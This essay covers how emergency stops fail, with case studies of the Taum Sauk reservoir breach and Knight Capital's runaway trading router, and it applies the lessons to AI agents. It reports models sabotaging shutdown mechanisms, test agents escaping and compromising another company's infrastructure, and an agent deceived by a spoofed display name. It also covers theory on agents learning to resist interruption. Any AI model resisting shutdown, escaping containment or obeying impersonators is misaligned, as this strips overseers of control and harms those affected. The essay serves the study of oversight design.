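# How systems built to be interruptible stop being so, and what this means for AI agents

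## What it takes for a system to be interruptible

A system is interruptible if an authorised person or device can halt it while it is running, in time, completely, and without unacceptable losses. The demand for this is old. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), the US Congress required interstate railroads in 1893 to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed. Factories, chemical plants and trading firms have since added their own stops. Software engineers often call theirs a kill switch, a control that quickly disables all or part of a system in an emergency. Lawmakers now want something similar for artificial intelligence. The EU's AI Act requires that whoever oversees a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 is called the AI Kill Switch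 Act.

The spread of AI agents makes these laws urgent. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions and carries them out with software tools. It can send an email or delete a file, whereas a chatbot would only write about doing so. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the loop, calls the tools and handles messages.

A system is interruptible only if every part of its stop path works, so a good stop button is not enough. The stop path covers everything from noticing a problem to ending it. It includes the sensor or person that notices the problem, the channel that carries the stop command, the permissions that let the command through, the code that handles it, and the actuator that carries it out, such as a brake, a valve, or a routine that closes an account.

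Perez would object to treating interruptibility as an engineering matter. He or she would say that talk of switches hides the real problem, which is the institutional one of who may stop what, and on what evidence. This objection has merit, and it is why the definition includes the word "authorised". But Perez also grants that the physics of braking sets the time a train needs to stop, and that no rule can shorten it. Giving someone the authority to use a stop path therefore doesn't provide the stop path itself.

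### Five conditions

For a stop to work, someone must be able to reach it, the system must obey it, it must cover every running copy of the system, it must take effect in time, and it must cause little enough disruption that people will use it.

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, calls for a function that a single human action sets off and that is available at all times, according to iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery*, an overview of the standard. An escalator's stop button meets that description. Yet in February 2026, at Davis station near Boston, a man fell at the foot of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped another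 rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. One pair of accidents proves little, but it suggests that a stop is effectively out of reach if nobody thinks of it.

Perez recounts an incident from July 2026 in which the people who noticed the harm had no way to reach the agents causing it. Several hundred OpenAI agents under test broke out onto the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own machines, but did not know where it came from. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

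Whether a machine tool obeys a stop command depends on its wiring and on which functions take priority. The electrical standard, as reproduced in a manual from the motor maker JVL, requires the emergency stop to override all other functions in all modes. Obedience is harder to ensure in AI agents, since a model may act to prevent the stop. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran over 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, made resistance more likely. These set-ups were contrived, but Perez also cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which models resisted shutdown in about 16% of cases, which is still too high for a design that relies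 on the model to allow shutdown.

Engineers can make an agent interruptible by putting the stop outside the model's control. A model's output changes nothing until the harness executes it, and the harness is conventional software, which an operator can halt by revoking a credential or cutting a connection. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) includes this requirement in its definition, under which operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. But an attacker can exploit a stop that accepts commands from anyone. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's.

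Unlike a lathe, an AI agent is spread over several places, and Perez lists six where someone might halt it. If the provider stops the model from producing anything new, instructions already issued may still go through. If the deployer cuts off one tool, the harness may retry or take another route. If someone shuts down the server that runs the harness, the harness may restart elsewhere. Shutting down the model's own servers leaves the harness running, with its calls already sent. The last two sites are the processors and the power supply, and cutting the power may destroy the logs that would show what happened. None of these measures recalls a message already sent. The sites are even harder to count when agents delegate to other agents, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) concludes that overseers need reliable tracking of every sub-process an agent has started or handed on.

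People need to be able to use a stop without losing or harming too much. Designers overlook this condition most easily, because it has nothing to do with whether the stop works. Airlines require pilots to abandon an unstable landing approach and go around again, yet pilots do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to Flight Safety Foundation figures cited by Perez. Perez classes this as a failure of decision. A go-around uses fuel and time and usually turns out to have been unnecessary, which is plausibly at least part of the reason. Stops can also cause harm. Washington's transit authority once left its escalator buttons unpublicised because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. A stop may also affect far more than the problem requires. When the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its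 models, the company withdrew the models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

One remedy is to offer options between leaving a system running and shutting it down, since people will use a less disruptive option sooner. Casper and colleagues describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which starts by limiting how often an agent may call its tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and keeps a non-recoverable kill switch for critical cases.

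### What "stop" means

Halting a system is only useful if it ends in a safe state, one in which people can leave it without its causing further harm. Many machines can still cause harm when they are off. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, warns in its manual on industrial robots that capacitors, springs and pressurised cylinders can hold dangerous energy, and that an arm may drop on a worker when hydraulic pressure fails. Leuze, a maker of industrial sensors, notes that gravity can pull down a vertical axis without a brake after someone has safely shut off the compressed air. The EU's Machinery Regulation therefore requires that loads not creep dangerously or fall freely, even if the power fails or the operator stops operating the machine.

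Normal operation helps keep the hot, pressurised contents of a chemical plant under control, and Perez warns that switching everything off suddenly can cause a runaway reaction or a leak of toxic gas. Operators therefore shut the plant down step by step, following a written procedure. Designers commonly arrange the automatic shutdown so that a loss of power or signal drives the process towards the safe state. A cut cable then stops the plant instead of silently disabling the shutdown.

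The machinery industry has had to be exact about all this. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop, and Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page from a maker of robot arms, puts them plainly:

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the machine goes off at once | Off |
| 1 | The machine comes to rest under control, then loses power | Off |
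| 2 | The machine comes to rest under control | On |

Each stop category has a drawback. In a category 0 stop, each joint of the robot brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its programmed path, as Universal Robots' *Glossary* explains. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path but relies on the controller for as long as the braking lasts, and a faulty controller may be the reason for the stop. The company's robots therefore use category 0 for a fault in the safety-related parts of the control system. Category 2 is the gentlest and the quickest to resume from, but according to wenglor's *Stop Category* it is not permitted as a response to danger. The clause in JVL's manual likewise requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or 1, depending on a risk assessment.

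Software has rough equivalents. An operator can kill a program, let it finish its current transaction and then exit, or pause it with its session and passwords still active. Pausing resembles category 2, and it is what a "pause" button on an AI agent typically does. Two people who both ask for a stop may therefore want different things. The AI Act requires a "halt in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, does not define it. For an agent, a definition has to cover in-flight work, meaning actions already started or queued when the stop command arrives, because a file transfer cut off halfway may be worse than one that finishes.

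### How long a stop takes

Stop time runs from the start of the fault, not from the moment someone presses the button:

stop time = detection + decision + delivery + taking effect

A first estimate of the harm follows:

damage = rate of harm × stop time

Even in hardware, the last term is rarely zero. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's zone of operation during the coast-down period, when the axis is still moving.

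Suppose an online shop lets an AI agent issue refunds. One morning a faulty update makes it refund orders that nobody has returned, 20 a minute at $50 each, so the shop loses $1,000 a minute. The stop goes like this:

| Part of the stop time | What happens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A dashboard shows the excess at its next refresh | 10 |
| Decision | The engineer on duty checks, then telephones a manager | 5 |
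| Delivery | The engineer logs in and sends the command | 1 |
| Taking effect | The 80 refunds already in the queue go out | 4 |
| Total | | 20 |

The loss is $20,000. A button that delivered the stop command in one second would save just under $1,000 of that. An alarm that caught the excess within one minute would save $9,000, and a stop command that also emptied the queue would save $4,000. Most of the time it takes to stop the system passes before or after the command is delivered, which is usual wherever a person has to notice a problem and decide what to do.

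If the shop speeds the agent up tenfold and the queue grows in proportion, the same fault costs $200,000, because stopping the agent still takes twenty minutes. To keep the loss at its earlier level, the shop would need to stop the agent within two minutes, which is less time than the engineer and the manager take to decide. And if the agent runs in equal shares on three servers and the stop command reaches only two, losses continue at a third of the rate until somebody finds the server it missed.

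The cost of stopping also affects the total loss, because a sensible person hesitates longer over an expensive stop. Suppose halting and restarting all refunds costs $6,000, and five more minutes of checking would show whether the fault is real. Stopping at once costs $6,000 either way. Waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false and $11,000 if it is true, because five minutes of losses add $5,000 to the cost of the stop. An engineer who wants to minimize the expected cost will stop at once only if the chance of a real fault exceeds 6,000/11,000, or about 55%. If a narrower stop costs $500, the threshold falls to 500/5,500, or about 9%.

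Multiplying the rate of harm by the stop time assumes that the rate is steady, but for many harms it isn't. Some harms speed up over time, so the estimate is too low. Others happen all at once when a limit is reached, and these are avoided only if the stop time is shorter than the time left before the limit.

### A different question with a similar name

AI theory uses "safe interruptibility" in a different sense, which concerns how interruptions affect what an agent learns from rewards. Orseau and Armstrong studied this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, and it earns 0. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot has more reason to stay inside and sort, although its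 owners would rather it carried boxes. An agent might similarly learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions. In a given situation, the designers' rule calls for an interruption with probability I. The agent follows an imposed policy, such as standing still, with probability θ × I, where θ is a cap between 0 and 1. Otherwise it follows its own policy, π. π is safely interruptible if, for any interruption rule and any imposed policy, θ can rise towards 1 over time while π still converges on behaviour that would be optimal if there were no more interruptions. The cap has to start below 1 because constant interruption could keep the agent from exploring enough to learn.

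Whether a learning method passes depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning passes because it values each action by assuming the agent will take the best available action next, so imposed actions do not distort its estimates. Sarsa, a closely related method, fails because it uses the next action the agent actually took, even if that action was imposed. A small change to Sarsa's update rule fixes this. The proofs for both methods assume a finite environment in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, pass.

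This mathematics assumes that the stop button works, and concerns what the agent learns from being interrupted. An agent could therefore be safely interruptible in this sense even if the stop command never reaches it. A program that learns nothing and has no disposition to resist can still be impossible to halt.

### Drift

Drift is a working system's gradual departure from its design through many small changes, each reasonable at the time. Stops are especially vulnerable to drift because they are rarely used. People notice within hours if a change breaks a part that does the daily work, but a broken stop goes unnoticed until an emergency or a proof test. A proof test is a periodic test that exercises a stop function to reveal hidden faults.

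Calling a failure drift means claiming that the stop once worked and that several changes, each made for a decent reason, weakened it. An investigation may contradict this by finding that the system never had an adequate stop, that one bad decision ruined a good one, or that a part wore out. These failures need different remedies. For example, reviewing every change more carefully does not help if the original design had no stop.

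Casper and colleagues also use "drift" for an agent whose behaviour no longer matches what its developers validated. This is different from the decay of a stop mechanism, which can happen while the system it is meant to stop behaves exactly as designed.

Four pressures seem likely to make a stop path drift from its design. The pursuit of speed lets a system do harm faster, while the people in the stop path react no faster than before. Redundancy, which means keeping spare parts and copies so that a service survives failures, can work against a deliberate halt because software that restarts whatever has gone down may restart what an operator has just shut off. Autonomy creep, in which an automated system is gradually allowed to do more without a person's approval, removes the people who would have noticed a problem and decided what to do. Dependency chains build up as the stop comes to rely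 on other services, such as a network or a login system, until one fault can disable both the system and the means of stopping it.

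## The Taum Sauk reservoir, 2005, where an emergency stop was weakened one change at a time

The Taum Sauk plant in Missouri stores energy by using two pumps to fill a mountaintop reservoir at night, when power is cheap. By day the water runs back down through the same machines, which then generate electricity. The utility AmerenUE owned the plant and ran it remotely from another power station. According to Siemens' *Taum Sauk Project Report* (2006), a study of the control system that AmerenUE's lawyers commissioned, nobody worked on site at night and the distant operators had no camera view of the water.

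Early on 14 December 2005 the pumps overfilled the upper reservoir. Water poured over the wall and washed away the rock beneath it, and the reservoir emptied within about 25 minutes. Leonard (2007) reported for the Associated Press that more than a billion gallons rushed through a state park and injured a family.

The upper reservoir was a ring of piled rock more than a mile around, with a ten-foot concrete wall on top. Dams of this kind usually have a spillway, a channel that lets excess water out safely. This one had none because no river feeds the reservoir, according to the *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) by staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licensed the plant. To prevent overflow, the designers relied entirely on automatic controls to switch off the pumps. An independent panel that FERC appointed could name only one other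 pumped-storage project of the mid-1960s built that way (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, 2006).

AmerenUE fitted new controls in autumn 2004, while contractors were lining the reservoir to stop its leaks. Three pressure sensors near the bottom measured the water's depth for the normal stop. A programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer, averaged their readings and shut down the first pump when the water reached 1592 feet above sea level and the second at 1596. The top of the wall's lowest section, panel 72, was at 1596.99 feet.

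The emergency stop used two conductivity probes hanging near the top of the reservoir, at elevations of 1596.0 and 1596.2 feet. Water touching either probe alone completed an electrical circuit and could trip the pumps. AmerenUE told Hendron and colleagues that its staff had dipped both probes in the reservoir that autumn and confirmed that the shutdown signal reached the plant. So the stop worked at first, but it shared its controllers with the normal stop, and Siemens found no hardwired protection that bypassed them.

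### Why the plant wanted fewer emergency stops

A normal stop slows the pumps gradually, but the probes cut them off abruptly. According to Rizzo's *Operation and Control at Taum Sauk*, part of an investigation by a consultant AmerenUE hired, this puts heavy stress on the tunnel and pipes. That stress is worth accepting in an emergency, but Rizzo thought repeated abrupt stops could significantly shorten the life of the equipment. Robot makers face a similar choice between cutting an arm's power at once and bringing it to a controlled stop.

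The plant therefore had a good reason to avoid nuisance trips, which are emergency stops that fire when there is no danger. Its settings made such trips likely. The lower probe hung at exactly the level where the second pump normally stopped, so a small wave on a full reservoir could reach it. On 30 November 2004, two weeks after the reservoir returned to service, the lower probe tripped a pump while the level reading was only 1595.0. A second pair of probes near the bottom stops the generators before they draw the water too low, and later that day a relay on one of these lost power and shut down both generators.

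The reservoir was also fuller than it used to be. Operators had read the level from a gauge fixed to the wall, and both had sunk about a foot since the 1960s. When the gauge showed 1596, the water was actually at about 1595, two feet below panel 72. The new sensors gave true heights, but the operators kept filling to 1596. As Rizzo points out, this inadvertently halved the margin, to about one foot.

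Rizzo would have lowered the level at which the normal stop acted and left the probes alone. AmerenUE's evidence suggests that this would have reduced output only slightly. When the plant cut its operating level by two feet in October 2005, the company's generation coordinator noticed no loss of output, according to testimony that AmerenUE cited in a 2007 filing to Missouri's Public Service Commission. He called any reduction "certainly insignificant", at least in that season.

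### A sixty-second delay

Instead, the plant made the emergency stop harder to trigger. On 1 December 2004, the day after the two trips, a contractor changed the program so that a probe had to stay wet for sixty seconds before its signal counted. If the probe dried for an instant, the timer restarted.

FERC found no record of why the contractor chose sixty seconds, and doubted that a wave would touch a probe for more than a few seconds. In sixty seconds, the water rises more than 1.5 inches with both pumps running and about 0.75 inches with one. In ten seconds, it rises about a quarter of an inch with both pumps and about an eighth of an inch with one.

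Ten seconds would probably have been enough, based on the plant's log. During 2005 the upper probe sent four signals, each lasting between one and nine seconds, that AmerenUE could not firmly explain. Three came during thunderstorms, when lightning may have induced a voltage in the wiring. This evidence is incomplete because the log did not cover the lower probe, which waves would reach first.

The one-minute delay alone mattered little, because with one pump running, the water took about sixteen minutes to climb from 1596 feet to the top of panel 72.

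### From "either probe" to "both probes"

On 15 February 2005 the same contractor changed the rule for the low-water probes so that the generators would stop only if both probes indicated low water. AmerenUE believes the purpose was to prevent false trips. The contractor made the same change to the high-water probes, which weakened the protection against overfilling because the pumps would now stop only if both probes were wet for sixty seconds. He later told FERC he could only hypothesize that he had wanted the two halves of the system to match.

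Engineers call such a rule voting logic. It sets how many sensors must agree before a system acts. Suppose each probe has a 1% chance of failing to respond to high water, and the two fail independently. If either probe can stop the pumps, the stop fails only when both probes fail:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If both probes must respond, the stop fails when at least one of them does:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or about 1 in 50

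The benefit is fewer nuisance trips. Suppose each probe also has a 5% chance of sending a false signal during a storm, again independently, and that two false signals in the same storm overlap. The options then compare as follows:

| Rule | Stop fails when needed | False stop in a storm |
|---|---|---|
| One probe only | 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 |
| Either of two | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 |
| Both of two | about 1 in 50 | 1 in 400 |
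| Any two of three | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 140 |

Requiring both probes makes the stop twice as likely to fail as with one. Adding a third probe, and letting any two of the three stop the pumps, would have prevented most false stops and kept most of the protection.

These figures assume that the probes fail independently, which was not really true at the plant. A wave that reaches one probe may well reach another hanging two or three inches higher, so requiring both protects less against false stops caused by waves than against those caused by a faulty relay. A single mistake can also disable both probes. If that happens once in a thousand demands, the "either" rule will fail at least that often, however reliable each probe is otherwise.

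If one controller lost contact with the other, the program still let a single working probe stop the pumps. But FERC noticed that a probe could fail without breaking communication, by continuing to signal that it was dry. The program would then wait indefinitely for a second wet signal.

No one would have known, either, that the water had reached the lower probe, because only the upper one raised an alarm and the system did not log contact with the lower one. Hendron and colleagues note that the usual practice is the reverse, with the first sensor warning the operators and the second shutting the machine down.

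### Probes above the top of the wall

Someone also raised the high-level probes. The contractor wrote on 2 December 2004 that he had been at the reservoir to raise them to 1596.5 feet. A drawing dated 10 December showed them at 1596.7 and 1596.9 feet, just below the top of panel 72. In September 2005, employees measured them at about 1597.4 and 1597.67 feet. At those heights, water could reach either probe only after it had begun to spill over the lowest part of the wall.

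An AmerenUE vice president told Hendron and colleagues that the probes might never have hung at the heights given in the drawing. Each cable carried two bands of tape, 18 inches apart. The bands roughly matched the probes' original and final positions, with no mark in between. AmerenUE later agreed that the probes were moved to an ineffective height on 1 December 2004.

It is less clear who moved them. Leonard reported that an investigation for the state commission named the contractor and a plant supervisor. AmerenUE replied that the supervisor was at a training course in St. Louis that day. The contractor told FERC that he himself had changed only the programs and that plant workers made any physical changes at his direction.

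The motive was probably to avoid needless shutdowns. In an October 2005 email, an AmerenUE employee recalled choosing the heights "so that normal wave action wouldn't cause nuisance trips". Factory workers bypass machine guards for much the same reason.

The mistake was also easy to miss from where the probes hung. The wall had settled unevenly, and its top beside the probes was at about 1598 feet, a foot higher than at panel 72. The probes were seven and four inches below this higher section, which would have looked safe to anyone who assumed the wall was level.

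### A mistyped tag, and tests that could not find the fault

The last change to the emergency stop was a mistake. On 16 September 2005 someone edited the program for the second pump and left two letters out of a tag, the label under which one controller reads another's data, so that pump's controller could no longer receive any signal from the probes. Nobody noticed the error in the 89 days before the disaster. Hendron and colleagues concluded that it played no part in the disaster, because the second pump had stopped before the water reached the probes.

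FERC found that the plant had no formal process for controlling changes to its programs and did not require tests afterwards. Whoever made a change decided how much to test and document it. Rizzo adds that the plant superintendent was responsible for both running the plant and keeping the dam safe.

The longer the gap between proof tests, the longer a broken stop can stay hidden. Suppose a device breaks at a constant rate λ, and people discover the fault only when they test it, at intervals of T. Shortly after a test it almost certainly works. At a later time t, the chance that it has failed is roughly λt, as long as that number is small. Averaging from 0 to T gives the standard approximation:

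average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2

A probe that fails on average once in fifty years has λ = 0.02 per year. With yearly tests, its average probability of failure is 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, the figure used above. Monthly tests reduce it to about 0.0008, and testing every ten years raises it to roughly 0.1.

If either of two independent probes can stop the pumps and both are tested at the same time, the average probability that both have failed is (λT)² / 3. With yearly tests this is about 0.00013, a third higher than the product of their separate averages, because both probes are most likely to have failed just before the next test. Staggering the tests would reduce this effect.

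The formula covers random breakdowns that a test would reveal, but the mistyped tag disabled the second pump's emergency stop in a single edit. A yearly test would have been a poor defence against that, so the plant needed to test the whole path, from a wet probe to a stopped pump, after every change to the program.

Even a test of the whole path could have failed to show whether the probes were at the right height. On 15 February 2005, the day of the change to "both", contractors checked the upper probe's alarm by lowering the probes into the water, which then stood at 1593.5 feet. This showed that a wet probe sent a signal, but not whether rising water would reach the probe in time. Checking that required comparing the probe's working height with the height of the wall at its lowest point.

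AmerenUE's staff came close to doing so. On 27 September 2005 they found the water within four inches of the top of a low stretch of wall, yet no probe had responded. Three days later they measured the probes at seven and four inches below the top of the wall beside them. In the October email about nuisance trips, the writer concluded that the lower probe should therefore have detected the water. That would have been true if the wall were level, but it was higher beside the probes, so the water was still about nine inches below the lower one. Either a broken probe or a misplaced one called for an investigation.

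Rizzo argues that the technicians could have caught the mistake without a survey if anyone had told them the design called for two feet between the water and the top of the wall. AmerenUE maintains that nobody that autumn realised the probes were effectively disabled.

### How the normal stop came loose

The defects in the emergency stop would have stayed hidden if the normal stop had kept working. The normal stop's pressure sensors sat inside long plastic pipes on the sloping inner face of the reservoir. To avoid piercing the new liner, the installers tied the pipes to steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom. They used turnbuckles, threaded connectors that tighten a cable when turned, but fitted no locking nuts. According to Rizzo, some of the turnbuckles could have come undone in a dozen turns.

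The turbulence from pumping probably shook them loose. As the pipes bowed sideways, they pulled the sensors upwards. This left less water above each sensor, so the controller calculated a reservoir level that was too low.

The first clear warning came on 25 September 2005, when wind from the remains of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall. Two days later, in calm weather, the superintendent saw that the water was higher than the readings indicated. The staff dropped one sensor from the average and added 0.4 feet to the readings from the rest. In early October they found the bowed pipes and lowered the automatic shutdown level by two feet, to an indicated 1594 feet. After that, according to FERC, they compared the readings with the actual water level only once a week. But the pipes were still moving, so the fixed correction became too small. By 14 December the readings were about four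 feet too low.

AmerenUE never made the repair. It had a design for stiffer supports by 25 October and all the materials by 23 November, but it had trouble booking a diver. FERC reports that the work was postponed until a planned lowering of the reservoir in spring 2006. AmerenUE disputes this, saying that the spring outages were for other work, that its engineers meant to fix the pipes that autumn, and that cost was never a consideration in scheduling the repair. In either case, the plant kept pumping with sensors its staff knew were loose.

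Rizzo surmises that AmerenUE felt able to wait because it believed the probes would act as a backup. If so, the emergency stop did harm before it failed, because it made a fault in the normal stop seem less urgent.

On the night of 13 December, the level reading fell by 1.5 feet within a minute while both pumps were running. Twenty minutes later the reading was only about 1.2 feet higher than before the drop, although the water should have risen by about three feet. The system recorded all this but had no alarm for an implausible rate of change. FERC thinks such an alarm, which would have sounded almost six hours before the dam broke, might have led an operator to investigate.

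The second pump stopped automatically at about 4:40 in the morning. FERC estimates that water began to spill over panel 72 at around 4:55. At 5:15 an operator shut down the remaining pump by hand, as the dispatcher had asked. The reading was 1593.7 feet, still 0.3 feet below the level set for the automatic stop. The dam gave way at about the same time.

### Which change mattered most

FERC puts the highest water level at about 1597.7 feet. Some of the estimates that Hendron and colleagues collected are lower, and none is as high as the upper probe. The lower probe was therefore probably wet and the upper one dry, though the system kept no record that could confirm this. Under the "both" rule, one wet probe was not enough to trigger the emergency stop.

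FERC also calculated that under the original rule, which let either probe stop the pumps after a ten-second delay, the lower probe would have shut them down and kept at least 3.6 more inches of water from going over the wall. But that probe hung 4.92 inches above the top of panel 72, so the reservoir would already have been overflowing by then.

The original rule might still have saved the dam. The overflow was deepest at panel 72, but the dam broke at panels 88 to 99. By FERC's figures, the top of the wall there was at about 1597.4 to 1597.5 feet, roughly level with the lower probe. The original rule would therefore have stopped the pumps at about the time still water reached the top of that section. Waves might have gone over anyway, and FERC does not claim that the dam would have held.

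The same figures make it possible to separate the effects of the changes. With one pump running, the water rises about 0.75 inches a minute. Ignoring waves and any water already lost over the wall, the stop would have acted at these levels:

| Height of the probes | Rule | Water level at the stop (feet) | Compared with the top of panel 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Either, no delay | 1596.00 | 12 inches below |
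| Original | Both, 60 seconds | 1596.26 | 9 inches below |
| December 2004 drawing | Both, 60 seconds | 1596.96 | a third of an inch below |
| As found | Either, 10 seconds | 1597.41 | 5 inches above |
| As found | Both, 60 seconds | 1597.73 | 9 inches above |

At their original height, the probes would have stopped the pump in time even with the delay and the "both" rule. By the time of the failure, they were too high for any rule to stop it before the water reached the top of panel 72. This supports Hendron and colleagues' conclusion that the emergency stop failed because of the probes' height.

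Drift is therefore only part of the explanation. Several changes weakened the stop, most of them made to avoid nuisance trips. But if AmerenUE has the date right, the change that left the stop unable to prevent an overflow came just sixteen days after the reservoir returned to service, before the "both" rule and the mistyped tag weakened it further. The margin was also small from the start, since even the first probe settings left less than a foot of wall above the water, and the dam's designers had intended two.

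## Knight Capital, 2012, and the price of speed in automated trading

At Taum Sauk, people weakened an emergency stop because it fired too often. Stock traders had another reason to do without safety checks, because a check takes time even when it finds nothing wrong. US regulators had already acted against the worst of this practice by 1 August 2012, when a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital traded for 45 minutes before anyone stopped it. Knight lost more than $460 million.

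### Trading without the broker's checks

Only registered brokers and dealers can be members of a US stock exchange. Everyone else trades through a broker, which is legally responsible for every order sent under its identifying code. By 2010, some brokers were lending their codes to clients such as hedge funds, whose orders then went to the exchange without passing through the brokers' computers. Traders called this unfiltered or "naked" access if nobody checked the orders on the way.

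Clients wanted to bypass their broker's risk checks and computers because doing so was faster. The Chicago Fed, part of the US central bank, explained in 2010 that high-frequency traders try above all to reduce latency, the delay in placing, filling or cancelling an order. A risk check adds latency because software has to hold each order while it looks up the client's limit, adds the order to those already outstanding, and compares the total with the limit. Sending the order through the broker's computers adds a further delay.

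These delays can be tiny, but traders are racing one another for the same shares. Suppose two firms each take 300 microseconds to react to a price, and one firm's orders must also pass a check that takes 20 microseconds. That firm's order arrives second every time, and the shares may already be gone.

In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, announced a new rule in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. The release cites a press report that unfiltered access made up 38% of average daily trading volume. A broker that wrote to the SEC gave a range of 10% to 38%. Either way, brokers had no means of stopping a good deal of trading, and might not even have known what their clients were doing.

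The SEC gave the example of a malfunctioning program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If two minutes pass before anyone notices, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Rule 15c3-5 ended unfiltered access by requiring brokers to apply checks before an order reaches the exchange. The checks must block orders that appear erroneous or would exceed a preset limit on credit or capital. The broker must control these checks itself, with narrow exceptions, and review them at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

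Requiring every firm to run checks also reduces the incentive to skip them. Wedbush Securities, a broker, told the SEC that applying certain filters to all orders would eliminate the difference in speed. But a firm can still gain an edge by running fewer checks than its rivals. In 2012 the Chicago Fed reported that firms often applied fewer checks to some strategies "in order to reduce latency", according to IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms ‘more common than anticipated,’ says Chicago Fed study* (2012). A few firms said they deployed altered code within minutes. Finextra's *Chicago Fed calls for tighter control of high speed traders* describes one firm in the study that had two runaway algorithms, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first.

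Some commenters thought the SEC's rule went too far, including the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which accepted that unfiltered access was risky but questioned the need to cover other arrangements. The SEC replied that a broker's own systems could malfunction too. Even so, it expected many brokers that traded for themselves, or for customers in the traditional way, to meet most of the rule with the checks they already had. The SEC brought its first enforcement action under the rule against Knight, a broker of this kind (SEC, 2013).

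### How an order router lost count

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The most complete description of its failure is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case. Knight agreed to the order and a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight checked customers' orders for mistakes in both its customer interface and its order management system. But the fault arose after these checks, in an automated router called SMARS, which divided customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders to send to exchanges. Knight had no adequate check on SMARS's output, such as comparing the orders leaving it with those going in.

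SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the SMARS code so that another application could use it. This disabled the count within Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterward, and the fault went unnoticed because nobody was using Power Peg.

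In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had activated Power Peg. Setting the flag to "yes" would start the new function on a server with the new code, but would still start Power Peg on a server with the old code.

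Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight SMARS servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring one to do so.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending a group of Knight staff emails that referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. If someone had acted on the first email, they would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost Knight any money.

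When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, Power Peg kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

In one attempt to fix the problem, the staff made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. They presumably thought the new code was at fault, and going back to the previous version is a normal response when a new release misbehaves. But the orders still carried the flag, which now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

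### Forty-five minutes

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 per order. The trades involved more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. The press release counts 4 million orders, but the full settlement describes these as completed trades and says only that SMARS sent "millions" of orders. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%.

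Dividing the loss by the time gives the average rate of harm:

$460 million / 45 minutes ≈ $10 million a minute

The actual rate probably rose when the staff removed the new code, but the SEC does not say when that happened. Knight also lost some of the money after the program had stopped. It was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others, which it did not own and would have to buy back. The loss came from these unwanted positions, so stopping the router was not enough to make the firm safe.

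The decision seems to have taken the longest of the four parts of the stop time. Senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up when the market opened, so they knew early that something was wrong. But the positions were collecting in the "33 Account", where Knight temporarily held trades from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell which source was responsible. Knight left SMARS trading while its technology team looked for the cause.

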